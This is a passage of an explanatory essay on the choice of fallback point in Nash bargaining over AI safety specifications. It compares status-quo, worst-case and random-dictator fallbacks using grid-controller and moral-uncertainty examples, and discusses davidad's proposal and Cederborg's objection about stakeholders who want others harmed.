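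### "No update" as a fallback in machine learning

The status quo causes none of these measurement problems in multi-task learning, where engineers train one model to do several tasks, such as detecting lanes, objects and free space for a self-driving car. Each task has a loss, which measures the model's errors on it, and a gradient, which shows how small changes to the model's parameters would affect that loss. A change that reduces one task's loss often increases another's.

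*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats every training step as a bargain among the tasks. The possible agreements are all parameter changes up to a small fixed length, and the fallback is to leave the parameters unchanged. If Δθ is the change and *g*ᵢ is the direction in which task *i* improves fastest, the task's utility is *g*ᵢᵀΔθ, its predicted improvement from a small change. The fallback therefore has utility 0 for every task.

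The Nash solution adds up the tasks' directions, each multiplied by a weight αᵢ. Up to the length of the step, the weights satisfy

$$g_i^\top \sum_j \alpha_j g_j = \frac{1}{\alpha_i}$$

The left side is task *i*'s gain from the combined update, so each task's weight is 1 divided by its gain, as in the grid negotiation.

In a model with two parameters, suppose the first task improves fastest in the direction (10, 0) and the second in the direction (−1, 1). Adding these gives (9, 1), and a step of length 1 in that direction improves the first task by about 9.9 but makes the second worse by 0.9. A Nash step of the same length goes in the direction (0.38, 0.92) and improves the first task by 3.8 and the second by 0.5, so the first task's much longer gradient no longer overrides the second's.

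Navon and colleagues tested their method, Nash-MTL, on QM9, a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules. On average, the shared model performed 62% worse than separate models trained on one task each, compared with 77% worse for the next best method and 178% worse for adding up the losses. Tasks can do worse under Nash-MTL than on their own because the fallback at each step protects a task only against becoming worse than it is at that moment.

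Later methods keep the same fallback but change other parts of the bargain. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives the tasks unequal weights, so that a main task can count for more than tasks that only support its training. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses the framework to combine "experts", which are specialised components within a model.

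*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a bargaining rule without a fallback. Each task moves the model towards the parameters that are best for that task, with more force the further away they are. The rule is meant to give the same result however engineers rescale a loss, as long as the rescaling preserves the ranking of outcomes. The Nash solution is guaranteed to stay the same only if they change the loss's unit or zero point. The new method did about as well as leading alternatives on standard benchmarks and far better where losses were badly scaled. The starting point can still affect where training ends, so the status quo may influence the outcome even though it is no longer in the formula.

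"No update" is an easy fallback because the model's parameters stay fixed during the bargaining step, whereas a society's circumstances change while people negotiate. But Nash-MTL stops once no small change would help every task, and repeated negotiations would stop in a similar way. If stakeholders renegotiate a specification every few years, with the current one as the fallback, they will stop changing it as soon as they reach the Pareto frontier, wherever on it they happen to be. An operator that obtained a payoff of 0.89 because of a rival's controller could then keep that payoff after the rival had gone out of business.

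### Two meanings of "worst case"

A worst-case fallback removes the need to forecast what would happen without a deal. In one version, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the anti-utopia point, each party's fallback is its own lowest feasible payoff. In the grid example this point is (0, 0), since the residents get 0 under one specification and the operator gets 0 under another. No single specification gives both of them 0, so the fallback need not be a possible outcome. The bargaining formula still works because it requires only a number for each party.

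The other version uses one event that would be terrible for everybody, such as human extinction. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) similarly assumes an "origin", a state that is among the worst for every individual, and evaluates other states by the product of people's gains over it. People may also choose extinction as the fallback because they expect unsafe AI to kill everybody unless stakeholders agree on a safe alternative.

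Either version is attractive because it ignores what the parties currently have. Two groups with the same preferences over specifications and outcomes get the same fallback, even if only one is prospering under present arrangements. Neither can hold out for more on the grounds that it would do well without a deal. When each party's fallback is its own minimum, no feasible outcome falls below it, so the parties also always have something to negotiate about.

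But under the worst-case fallback, a party can end up worse off than under the status quo. In the grid example, this fallback gives the operator 0.667. The operator would accept that if it got 0.6 without a deal, but not if a rival's controller would give it 0.8. In that case, the residents would get no contract unless a government imposed the agreement by law, even though the calculation looks fairer.

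### Why the worst case can reverse a ranking

The choice between these fallbacks can matter a lot, as in an example from a debate about "deep democracy", the idea that decisions should respond to every person's values. Two groups with different worldviews must choose between options A and B. One group cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to its amount, and the other cares mostly about what happens nearby.

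| | Option A | Option B | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains over the status quo | 2, 10 | 4, 6 | 20 and 24 |
| Gains over the worst case | 10,002, 12 | 10,004, 8 | 120,024 and 80,032 |

B wins if the fallback is the status quo, but A wins easily if it is the worst case. The options are the same in both cases, and the first worldview still prefers B by 2 points while the second prefers A by 4.

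The ranking flips because the product depends on proportional changes in each worldview's gain. With the status quo as the fallback, switching from A to B doubles the first worldview's gain and cuts the second's by 40%, so the product rises by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). With the worst case as the fallback, the same switch increases the first worldview's gain by only 0.02%, because that worldview is already 10,000 points above its worst case. The second's gain falls by a third, so the product also falls by about a third.

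The worldview that cares about immense suffering loses influence because there is so much suffering it wants to avoid. The choice of units doesn't cause this, since the Nash solution doesn't depend on them.

A far milder worst case than 10,000 would also reverse the result. The second worldview's worst case is 2 points below the status quo. If the first worldview's were also 2 points below, A and B would tie, with a product of 48 each, and anything lower would favour A. The parties could therefore agree about the merits of A and B, and about everything likely to happen, and still get different answers depending on whether they counted some remote disaster as feasible.

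If the parties can use lotteries, the choice is less abrupt, but the two fallbacks still lead to different solutions. Under the status quo, the best mixture is B with a probability of 75% and A with a probability of 25%, which gives gains of 3.5 and 7 and a product of 24.5. Under the worst case, the solution is still A with certainty. If we treat the two worldviews' points as comparable, the egalitarian rule also reverses its choice between the two pure options, picking B under the status quo and A under the worst case. The smallest gain over the status quo is 2 under A and 4 under B, whereas over the worst case it is 12 under A and 8 under B.

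A shared catastrophe can have the same effect. If the residents and the operator both rate extinction at −10 on their scale from 0 to 1, the gap between extinction and their worst specification is ten times the gap between their worst and best specifications. With extinction as the fallback, the Nash solution gives them (0.51, 0.74), close to the (0.50, 0.75) from maximising an equally weighted sum. When the fallback is far below every option, choosing one specification over another barely changes either party's gain over the fallback, so the weights hardly change either.

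Now suppose the operator rates extinction at only −1. The residents' agreed payoff falls to 0.10 and the operator's rises to 0.99. If the ratings are swapped, the residents get 1 and the operator gets 0. As is normal in bargaining, the party that fears extinction more, relative to what it has at stake in the specification, concedes more. It is hard to see why this fear should decide a region's blackout limit when neither side intends to cause extinction.

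### Options that nobody wants

When the fallback is each party's lowest feasible payoff, adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can still change the agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor who gives equal consideration to two moral theories, one that counts the welfare of all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The applications for funding, slightly simplified, are as follows.

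| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the two theories' fallbacks, which are their lowest payoffs, are 10 and 0. The Nash solution funds disease eradication, where the gains of 5 and 9 multiply to 45. The cash programme has a product of 0 because it gives the first theory no gain. Adding the rat experiment lowers the first theory's fallback to −50. The products become 600 for the cash programme and 585 for disease eradication, so the money goes to cash. Including an application that neither theory recommends funding has therefore led to a worse outcome for the first theory, the one that rates that application lowest.

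As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point to calculating each party's minimum from the Pareto frontier alone. Both theories prefer the cash programme to the rat experiment, so the experiment isn't on the frontier, and adding or removing it has no effect. But the remedy fails if an option that is terrible for one party is slightly better than any other for another party. Suppose another application scores −50 when all animals count and 10.1 when only humans do. It is on the frontier because no other option gives the second theory as much. The first theory's fallback therefore drops to −50 again, and the money goes back to the cash programme.

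Parties to safety negotiations often filter out terrible options, which can raise a fallback set at the worst feasible payoffs. For example, the veto rule that Dong and colleagues favour could remove a specification that nobody expected the solver to choose and still change which of the remaining ones it chose. Upgrading the AI system could have the opposite effect, because a more capable system can do more harm as well as more good. The added harm lowers the worst feasible payoffs unless the parties exclude it in advance.

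Using a single named catastrophe such as extinction as the fallback makes the result less sensitive to the list of options, since adding another bad specification doesn't change how people rate extinction, but it makes those ratings more important. If the rule is that nobody can be left worse off than under extinction, a party can try to remove an outcome it merely dislikes by claiming that extinction would be preferable. Someone who would truly rather everybody died than see an enemy prosper can block the outcome without lying. If enough parties rule out one another's options in this way, there may be nothing left to agree on, and the formal fallback is then the catastrophe itself.

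## A randomly chosen dictator as the fallback

Bargaining from the status quo favours whoever is doing well today, and bargaining from the worst case makes the agreement depend on disasters that nobody intends to cause. In August 2023, davidad proposed a fallback that seems to avoid both problems, in *A list of core AI safety problems*. The post lists thirteen difficulties and briefly says how the design that became Safeguarded AI would deal with each. On the last, fairness, davidad argued that anyone planning to change the world's course with very powerful AI ought to propose something as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, partly so that engineers and governments can work together without hiding their goals. davidad proposed accepting differing models and specifications from all stakeholders and looking for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random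 dictator policy".

Nobody has to draw a dictator, because the bargaining formula uses only each person's expected payoff from the draw.

### The calculation

Read literally, the proposal has the solver find the policy *a*ⱼ that each stakeholder *j* likes best and score it for every stakeholder. Averaging over the *n* possible winners gives party *i* the fallback

$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i(a_j)$$

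The solver then computes the Nash solution from these fallbacks.

In the three-party grid dispute, the operator would get 1.0 if it won the draw and imposed the loose limit, 0.6 if the hospitals won and imposed the strict limit, and 0.2 if the rural district won and imposed its cap. The operator's fallback is the average of these, 0.6. The same calculation gives the hospitals 0.57 and the rural district 0.47.

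With only these three specifications, the parties have nothing to bargain over. Every mixture of the three lies on the Pareto frontier, including the fallback, which selects each with probability one third. The Nash solution is therefore to hold the draw. But suppose engineers design a fourth specification, with a moderate blackout limit and local backup power, that gives the operator 0.7, the hospitals 0.7 and the district 0.6. No party ranks it first, so the fallback doesn't change. All three prefer the fourth specification to the draw, and the Nash solution adopts it with certainty.

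### Equal chances, unequal prospects

The main attraction of the draw is that it gives the parties equal standing. A party's chance of winning doesn't depend on its wealth, how well the present grid serves it or what it could arrange for itself if the talks failed. The parties also don't have to forecast the world without the controller, so they can't argue about when the old power station will close. A gamble between extremes is usually a poor outcome, so there is often a compromise that everyone prefers. In the two-party grid example, the draw is worth 0.5 to each party, while the agreement is worth 0.608 to the first and 0.631 to the second.

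A random-dictator fallback is also less affected than a worst-case fallback by options that nobody wants. In the earlier example, a donor weighs a theory on which all animals count against one on which only humans do. The first theory ranks the vegan leaflets highest and the second ranks the cash programme highest, so the fallback is (15, 5). The Nash solution funds disease eradication with 78% probability and the leaflets with 22%. Adding the rat experiment leaves both the fallback and the solution unchanged, because neither theory ranks it first.

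That protection disappears if somebody ranks a terrible option first. The application that scored −50 under the first theory and 10.1 under the second would rank first under the second theory. The first theory's fallback score would fall from 15 to −15, and the money would go to the cash programme, as it did under the worst-case fallback.

Equal chances of winning don't give the parties equal prospects, either. The rural district has the lowest fallback of the three because both of the other parties' favourites give it only 0.2. The operator does fairly well when the hospitals win. A party gets more from the draws it loses when its interests overlap with the winner's.

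The proposal also requires several forecasts instead of one. To score each party's favourite policy, the solver has to predict what would happen if the controller served only the operator, or only the district. Nobody has run a grid that way, so there are no outage records to check the predictions against. With a more powerful AI system, a world model is probably least reliable for these policies that serve a single party.

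### Bargaining among moral theories

davidad's post gives no source for this fallback, but it had already appeared in philosophy. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom left the procedure open. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, filled it in with the Nash solution. The fallback was a lottery in which each act's probability equals the person's credence, or degree of belief, that this act is best.

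Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were more cautious, listing the random dictator as one reasonably natural candidate alongside each theory's worst payoff and an outside baseline such as doing nothing. They didn't argue separately that moral theories are entitled to a lottery, but they proved a result that makes the random dictator look less arbitrary. When two theories disagree about two options and each theory's fallback is its worst payoff, the Nash solution is the random dictator's lottery.

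Because a person usually finds some theories more plausible than others, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used a weighted product:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i)^{p_i}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the person's credence in theory *i*, and the credences add up to 1. With a random dictator as the fallback, credence affects both the draw and the product. A theory with a credence of 75% is three times as likely to be chosen as one with 25%, and a given percentage increase in its gain counts three times as much in the product.

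Greaves pointed out that when there are only two options, bargaining from this fallback always results in the fallback itself. Suppose a person is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Under the model, the person should choose a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat, however serious the possible wrong. The same would happen with a yes-or-no clause in a specification. If nine of ten stakeholders slightly preferred a loose rule that would ruin the tenth, bargaining over that clause alone would leave the tenth with a 10% chance of avoiding ruin.

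Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubted that people want lotteries of this kind. Many donors who are torn between two charities like to split their money. When the value of a donation is proportional to its size, the Nash solution is indifferent between splitting the money and drawing lots for the whole sum, but few of these donors would be. Similarly, most people would see a grid controller that alternated between two limits as a compromise, but not one that drew lots to decide which limit applies for the next ten years, even if every party's expected utility were the same.

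### One clause at a time

The most awkward finding for bargaining over specifications is about how many decisions to bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters much more, and to common-sense morality, under which the decision about killing matters much more.

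| Jenny's choice | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, the random dictator's lottery is worth 0 to each of them. They agree to let two die and fund extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each. If they bargain over the decisions separately, each decision has only two options, so a coin flip settles each one. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value for each theory is 0 instead of 9.

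A specification for a grid controller could easily contain dozens of clauses on blackouts, repair times, prices and maintenance. Parties who settled these one by one could miss most of the trades that make bargaining worthwhile. Bargaining over everything at once could recover those trades, but there is no natural limit on what to include. The same parties will also negotiate about hospitals and roads, and could trade a concession on the grid for one on either of those. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered it arbitrary to stop short of a complete list of decisions, which would be impractical.

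Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replied that there is a principled stopping point. A theory of what to do under uncertainty is for people making a decision, so the options should be the plans a person can decide on in that situation. Nobody can decide today on a plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so the theories should bargain over both decisions together.

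This works better for one person than for a group of stakeholders. What a committee can decide depends on its agenda, staff and deadline, and somebody has to set those. An automated solver could consider far more clauses together than a committee, but the stakeholders would find its proposal harder to review.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below a version of the standard approach, which chooses the act with the highest expected moral value, partly because of Jenny's problem. In the version published in 2024, they called it an open question which of the two is better.

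### Shares instead of tickets

Kaczmarek and colleagues also use a different fallback when the parties are dividing something like money. They model a market in which each moral theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. A theory that makes no deal spends its share as it likes. Plant (2022) sketched this idea earlier in *Wheeling and dealing*. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast this approach with choosing whichever fallback gives the best results.

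Shares don't work for choices that can't be divided. In one example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and canaries in another, and using half the bricks on each shaft would kill all the animals. For such choices, they suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket and letting the theories make contracts before the draw.

| | All animals count equally | Canaries count for less |
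|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Value of a fair draw | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither shaft is not the best option under either theory, but it is better than the random draw under both, and it is the Nash solution. Stakeholders in an AI system could likewise divide a safety-testing budget by shares and use lottery tickets to choose who sets a blackout limit.

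Sometimes the theories have no contract to make. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The tickets then give a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to let the theories bargain as though the draw were real, then choose whichever option has the highest probability after any contracts.

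Imaginary delegates can bargain as though a draw were real when it isn't, but actual stakeholders would notice. The fallback would then be majority rule, so a group with 51% of the tickets would know that it would get its favourite if the talks failed, and would have no reason to make concessions.

### What the dictator may choose

The proposal changed considerably in the comments under davidad's post, where a reader, Cederborg, objected that some people would use a dictator's power to hurt others. davidad answered that the winner of the draw would dictate only "which Pareto improvement is chosen", with "no superintelligence" (no AI system far more capable than people) as the baseline. The winner can therefore choose any policy that leaves nobody worse off than they would be if no such system existed.

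For the grid, the equivalent baseline is the existing equipment without the controller, which gives the residents 0.1 and the operator 0.6. If the residents win the draw, they can choose any outcome that gives the operator at least 0.6. On the frontier *u*_O = 1 − *u*_R², the most they can get is √0.4, or about 0.632. If the operator wins, it must leave the residents with at least 0.1, so it can get at most 0.99.

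| | Residents | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the controller | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Residents win the draw | 0.632 | 0.6 |
| Operator wins the draw | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Average, used as the fallback | 0.366 | 0.795 |
| Nash agreement | 0.411 | 0.831 |

Ordinary bargaining from the status quo gave (0.40, 0.84), so the draw moves the agreement by only about 0.01 for each party. The unrestricted version gave (0.608, 0.631), so the restriction removes most of what the residents gained from having a random dictator as the fallback.

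The parties have also lost most of their equal standing. Each still has one ticket, but the other party's baseline limits what that ticket is worth. If the residents' ticket is drawn, the operator still gets at least 0.6, whereas if the operator's is drawn, it can hold the residents at 0.1.

The clarified proposal also depends on the forecast again, with all its difficulties. If a rival developer's controller would otherwise give the parties (0.2, 0.8), the agreement under the clarified proposal falls to (0.335, 0.888), and bargaining directly from that status quo gives (0.333, 0.889). An analyst who could shift the forecast would have about as much influence with the draw as without it. For the three-party dispute, with the minimum bars as the baseline, the result is the same with or without the draw, a mixture of 22% loose limit, 62% strict limit and 16% district cap.

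### Midpoint domination

A theorem about the Nash solution explains why the clarified draw changes so little. Let *b*ᵢ be party *i*'s baseline, and let *M*ᵢ be the most that party can get while everybody else keeps at least their own baseline. If every winner leaves the losers exactly at their baselines, the draw is worth

$$b_i + \frac{M_i - b_i}{n}$$

to party *i*. With two parties, this is the midpoint between the party's baseline and its maximum. A bargaining rule satisfies midpoint domination if it always gives every party at least this much.

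The condition goes back to *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981), which studies a game in which two people dividing goods choose what utility functions to report. In 1983, Hervé Moulin proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that selects a single agreement and satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel, 2004) recounts Moulin's theorem and proves a similar one that replaces independence with the requirement that an agreement stay the same when the fallback moves towards it.

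To see why the Nash solution passes the test, we can rescale the utilities so that every party gains 1 under it. The gains at any feasible outcome then add up to at most *n*, because moving slightly towards an outcome with a larger total would increase the product of the gains. A winner who leaves everybody else at the baseline therefore gains at most *n*. A one-in-*n* chance of that gain is worth at most 1, which every party already gets from the Nash solution.

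If the status quo is the baseline, the ordinary Nash agreement is at least as good for every party as the restricted draw. In the grid example, the agreement gives the residents 0.40 and the operator 0.84, while the draw gives them 0.37 and 0.80. Making the draw the fallback therefore gives no party protection it lacked before. It can only move the agreement to a slightly different point on the frontier, and if the frontier is straight, the agreement doesn't move because it already coincides with the draw.

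The unrestricted draw has the same relationship to the worst case. In the two-party grid, an unrestricted winner takes 1 and leaves the other side with 0, its worst payoff. Bargaining directly from the worst case gives the residents 0.577, and adding the draw raises this to 0.608. Switching the baseline from the worst case to the status quo has a much larger effect, lowering their payoff by 0.18 without the draw and 0.20 with it. The random dictator is mostly a small adjustment to one of the other two fallbacks here, and the important decision is how low the dictator may push the losers' payoffs.

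The theorem requires that some party can always gain by pushing another down towards its baseline. de Clippel gives an example in which this fails. Two parties with baselines of 0 can choose (1, 1), (2, 0) or a lottery over them. The second party's favourite is (1, 1), which also gives the first party 1. Choosing a dictator at random is therefore worth (1.5, 0.5) on average, but the Nash solution is (1, 1), so the first party would prefer the random draw. Negotiations over specifications may often resemble this example, since one stakeholder's favourite can be quite good for another, as the hospitals' favourite is for the operator.

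*Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like Nash's, beats a fair draw for both parties, and derives the solution from this property together with other conditions. The discrete Raiffa solution, which de Clippel describes, uses the draw repeatedly. The parties treat the average of the dictated outcomes as a partial agreement, make it the new baseline, and repeat until they reach the frontier. Starting from the grid's status quo, the averages are (0.366, 0.795), (0.410, 0.830), and then (0.411, 0.831), where they settle. To three decimal places, this is the same agreement as under davidad's clarified proposal.

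davidad recommended the combination because it "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality". Moulin's theorem suggests a better use for the draw, as a test that a bargaining rule should pass. Parties who want an agreement that is never worse than an equal draw can get one by applying the Nash solution directly to whatever baseline they have chosen, as long as de Clippel's condition holds.

### Who gets a ticket

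Anyone who uses a draw has to decide who enters it. davidad's post mentions fairness to "all citizens" but also accepting specifications from "all stakeholders", a very different group that includes engineers and governments. A grid operator has the same chance as a city if each organisation gets one ticket, but if each person gets one, a million residents would almost certainly win, and the unrestricted fallback would be close to (1, 0). The clarified version limits this effect, because even a million tickets can't push the operator below 0.6 or raise the residents above 0.632.

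When each party gets an equal ticket, a group can also gain by splitting. Suppose the residents register as two districts with identical preferences. In the unrestricted version, they now hold two of the three tickets, so the fallback moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.67, 0.33). They also contribute two factors to the Nash product. Their agreed payoff rises from 0.61 to 0.77, and the operator's falls from 0.63 to 0.41. Most of the change comes from the extra ticket, which alone would raise the residents' payoff to 0.74. The operator could respond by registering its suppliers as separate parties too.

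The weights that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use prevent this. If the residents have a total weight of one half, each district gets a quarter of the tickets and an exponent of a quarter. The two identical factors multiply to one factor with an exponent of a half, so the agreement stays at (0.608, 0.631). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence. For moral theories, the weights come from a person's credences, but stakeholders have no such source and would have to agree on the weights before bargaining about anything else.

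The formula also can't rank the options if one stakeholder values all outcomes equally, because that stakeholder's gain is always 0, which makes the product 0 for every option. Greaves noticed the same problem with theories. The model "falls near-silent" if a person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. With stakeholders, the easy solution is to leave an indifferent party out of both the product and the draw.

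Partial indifference is harder to deal with. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random dictator's payoffs aren't well defined if a theory has several favourites and other theories care which one it picks. They set the problem aside, but it can change the agreement a good deal. Suppose two specifications both give the residents 1, but one gives the operator 0.4 and the other gives it 0. The operator's own favourite gives it 1 and the residents 0. If the residents would pick the specification that gives the operator 0.4, the fallback is (0.5, 0.7), with the residents' payoff first, and the agreement is the same. If they would pick the one that gives the operator 0, the fallback is (0.5, 0.5) and the agreement is (0.67, 0.60). The residents therefore get 0.17 more in the agreement if they would pick the harsher specification, even though that choice gives them nothing extra in the draw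 and the draw never takes place.

Restricting each winner to Pareto-optimal favourites would rule out the harsher choice here. With three or more parties, ties could remain, because the residents might not care whether the hospitals or the operator got what was left over. A second draw could then let another party choose among the residents' favourites. But neither rule helps if a stakeholder strictly prefers the specification that leaves somebody else with nothing.

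## When some stakeholders want others to be harmed

Some people want others to be harmed for its own sake, not just as leverage to win concessions. Bargaining solutions take each party's utilities as given, so they count these hostile preferences like any others. This may not matter much in a dispute over a power grid, where the worst a spiteful stakeholder could ask for is probably a neighbour's blackout. Thomas Cederborg argued that it matters a great deal when people bargain over a very powerful AI system. If the fallback is a random dictator, whoever wants to do the most harm gets the most influence.

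### A parliament of people

Cederborg first made this argument about a different proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do if its builders could reliably give it any goal. Roughly, it should do what living people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, as far as their wishes would then agree. Where they would disagree, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* borrows Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a minority can use its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. For example, a small group of animal-rights activists could protect animals from a majority that gains little by hurting them.

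The original description of this "parliamentarian CEV" includes no fallback. (The "Fallback CEV" proposed on the same page is a backup procedure in case the first result is horrifying.) The model that parliamentarian CEV borrows, from Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009), doesn't include one either. In that model, the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The pretence stops a narrow majority from ignoring everybody else. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a voting rule that really does give each option this chance.

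The disagreement point is implicitly a random dictator. Delegates who fail to make a deal vote for their own favourites, and each expects every favourite to win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which is equivalent to picking a dictator at random.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagined a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. Unless the other delegates offer them something, the fanatics' delegates will vote for this maximum punishment, and everyone bargains as though it might happen. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates therefore agree to the lesser punishment, which can be horrific if the AI could think of something far worse.

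Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, an ordinary person's expected value without a deal is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Getting nothing is slightly better, so the 1% can demand all the resources in return for doing no harm.

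The problem of some members wanting to harm others hardly arises in Bostrom's original parliament, where the members are moral theories. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it would be surprising if somebody found two theories plausible and one of them demanded that the other be hurt. Among billions of people, however, some will certainly want to hurt others. But removing the lottery from the parliament would bring back majority rule, which would leave the other 49% with no protection.

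### One hostile person in a hundred

In April 2024, Cederborg raised the same objection in the comments under *A list of core AI safety problems*, where davidad had proposed the random dictator explicitly. A small example shows how it works. Of 100 people, 99 would use a dictator's power to give everyone a payoff of 1. The last person would give each of the others −1,000. Having no AI system is worth 0 to everybody. An ordinary person's fallback is

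$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000) = 0.99 - 10 = -9.01$$

Any agreement worth more than −9.01 is better for an ordinary person than the draw, including many that are far worse than having no AI at all.

The Nash solution's choice among these agreements depends on what compromises the hostile person would accept. If that person cares about harm in exact proportion to its size, every reduction in the others' suffering makes the outcome proportionally worse for the hostile person. The parties can then do no better than hold the draw, and each ordinary person expects −9.01.

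Now suppose there is also a lesser punishment, which gives each of the others −5. On the hostile person's scale, the outcome in which everyone gets 1 is worth 1, the lesser punishment is worth 51 and the maximum punishment is worth 101. The draw is worth 2 to the hostile person, so they reject the outcome in which everyone gets 1. If the Nash product has one factor for each of the 100 people, the solution is a lottery between that outcome and the lesser punishment.

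| Payoff to others under the maximum punishment | Their fallback | Chance of the lesser punishment | Their agreed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 4% | 0.78 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 19% | −0.12 |
| −100,000 | −999.01 | 100% | −5 |

In the first row, the hostile person is far from dominating the bargain. The other 99 people contribute 99 of the 100 factors and end up better off than they would be without AI. But their position gets worse as the maximum punishment becomes more severe, even though the hostile person's utilities and the lesser punishment stay the same. In the last row, the one hostile person in a hundred gets the lesser punishment imposed with certainty. A more capable AI system can presumably cause more suffering, so upgrading the system could move the parties down the table.

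The worst-case fallback is even more vulnerable because ordinary people start from their lowest payoff, −1,000, instead of −9.01. The Nash solution then imposes the lesser punishment with certainty, even in the first row. With no AI as the fallback, the solution gives everybody 1. The hostile person prefers this to no AI, and their wish for more doesn't outweigh the losses of the other 99 people.

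### Uncompromising people

davidad's reply, which limited the winner of the draw to Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, moved the proposal towards that safer fallback. In the example, a hostile winner must leave everyone else with at least 0, which raises an ordinary person's fallback from −9.01 to at least 0.99.

This floor still allows punishment if it applies only to expected payoffs. A hostile winner could choose a one-in-six chance of the lesser punishment and a five-in-six chance of the outcome in which everyone gets 1, because the others' expected payoff would be exactly 0. Applying the floor to every possible outcome would prevent this, but it would also rule out almost any useful policy, since nearly all carry some risk to somebody.

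Cederborg agreed that the floor ruled out punishing heretics, but answered that it also ruled out everything else. Some people consider punishing heretics a moral duty and find a powerful AI that neglects this duty unacceptable. Cederborg imagined two such people, Gregg and Jeff, who define heresy so differently that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Gregg or Jeff will then consider anything that makes a person's life better to be worse than no AI. No Pareto improvement exists, so the dictator has nothing to choose from.

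The argument requires that neither Gregg nor Jeff would consent in exchange for something else they want. A reader of Cederborg's 2025 post tested this with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each. One machine can make twenty more cakes, and another can torture people. Heretics want cake and no torture. The fanatic gains one point for each cake he receives and each unit of torture a heretic suffers, and loses one for each cake a heretic receives. If the fanatic gets eleven of the new cakes, each heretic gets one, and nobody is tortured, then everyone is better off, since the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 points and each heretic gains 1.

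That division is the Nash solution with the status quo as the fallback, if people can cut the cakes. More generally, if the fanatic loses *k* points for each cake a heretic receives, each heretic gets 2/(1 + *k*) cakes.

| Points the fanatic loses per heretic's cake | Fanatic's new cakes | Each heretic's new cakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 18.2 | 0.2 |

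So hostile preferences don't necessarily prevent a Pareto improvement, but they leave everybody else with less. The status-quo fallback protects the heretics from torture but still gives the fanatic most of the cake. The fanatic's net gain is 2 points in every row, because the additional cake only makes up for the displeasure of seeing heretics eat.

Hostility is harder to compensate when it is mutual. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each lose *k* points for every cake the other receives. If Gregg gets *x* new cakes and Jeff gets *y*, their gains are *x* − *ky* and *y* − *kx*, which add up to (1 − *k*)(*x* + *y*). When *k* is 1 or more, meaning each cares at least as much about the other's losses as about his own gains, this total can't be positive, so no amount of new cake will make them both better off. This can happen even if neither is completely uncompromising. When *k* is greater than 1, they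 would both prefer to have their existing cakes destroyed, which would be a Pareto improvement.

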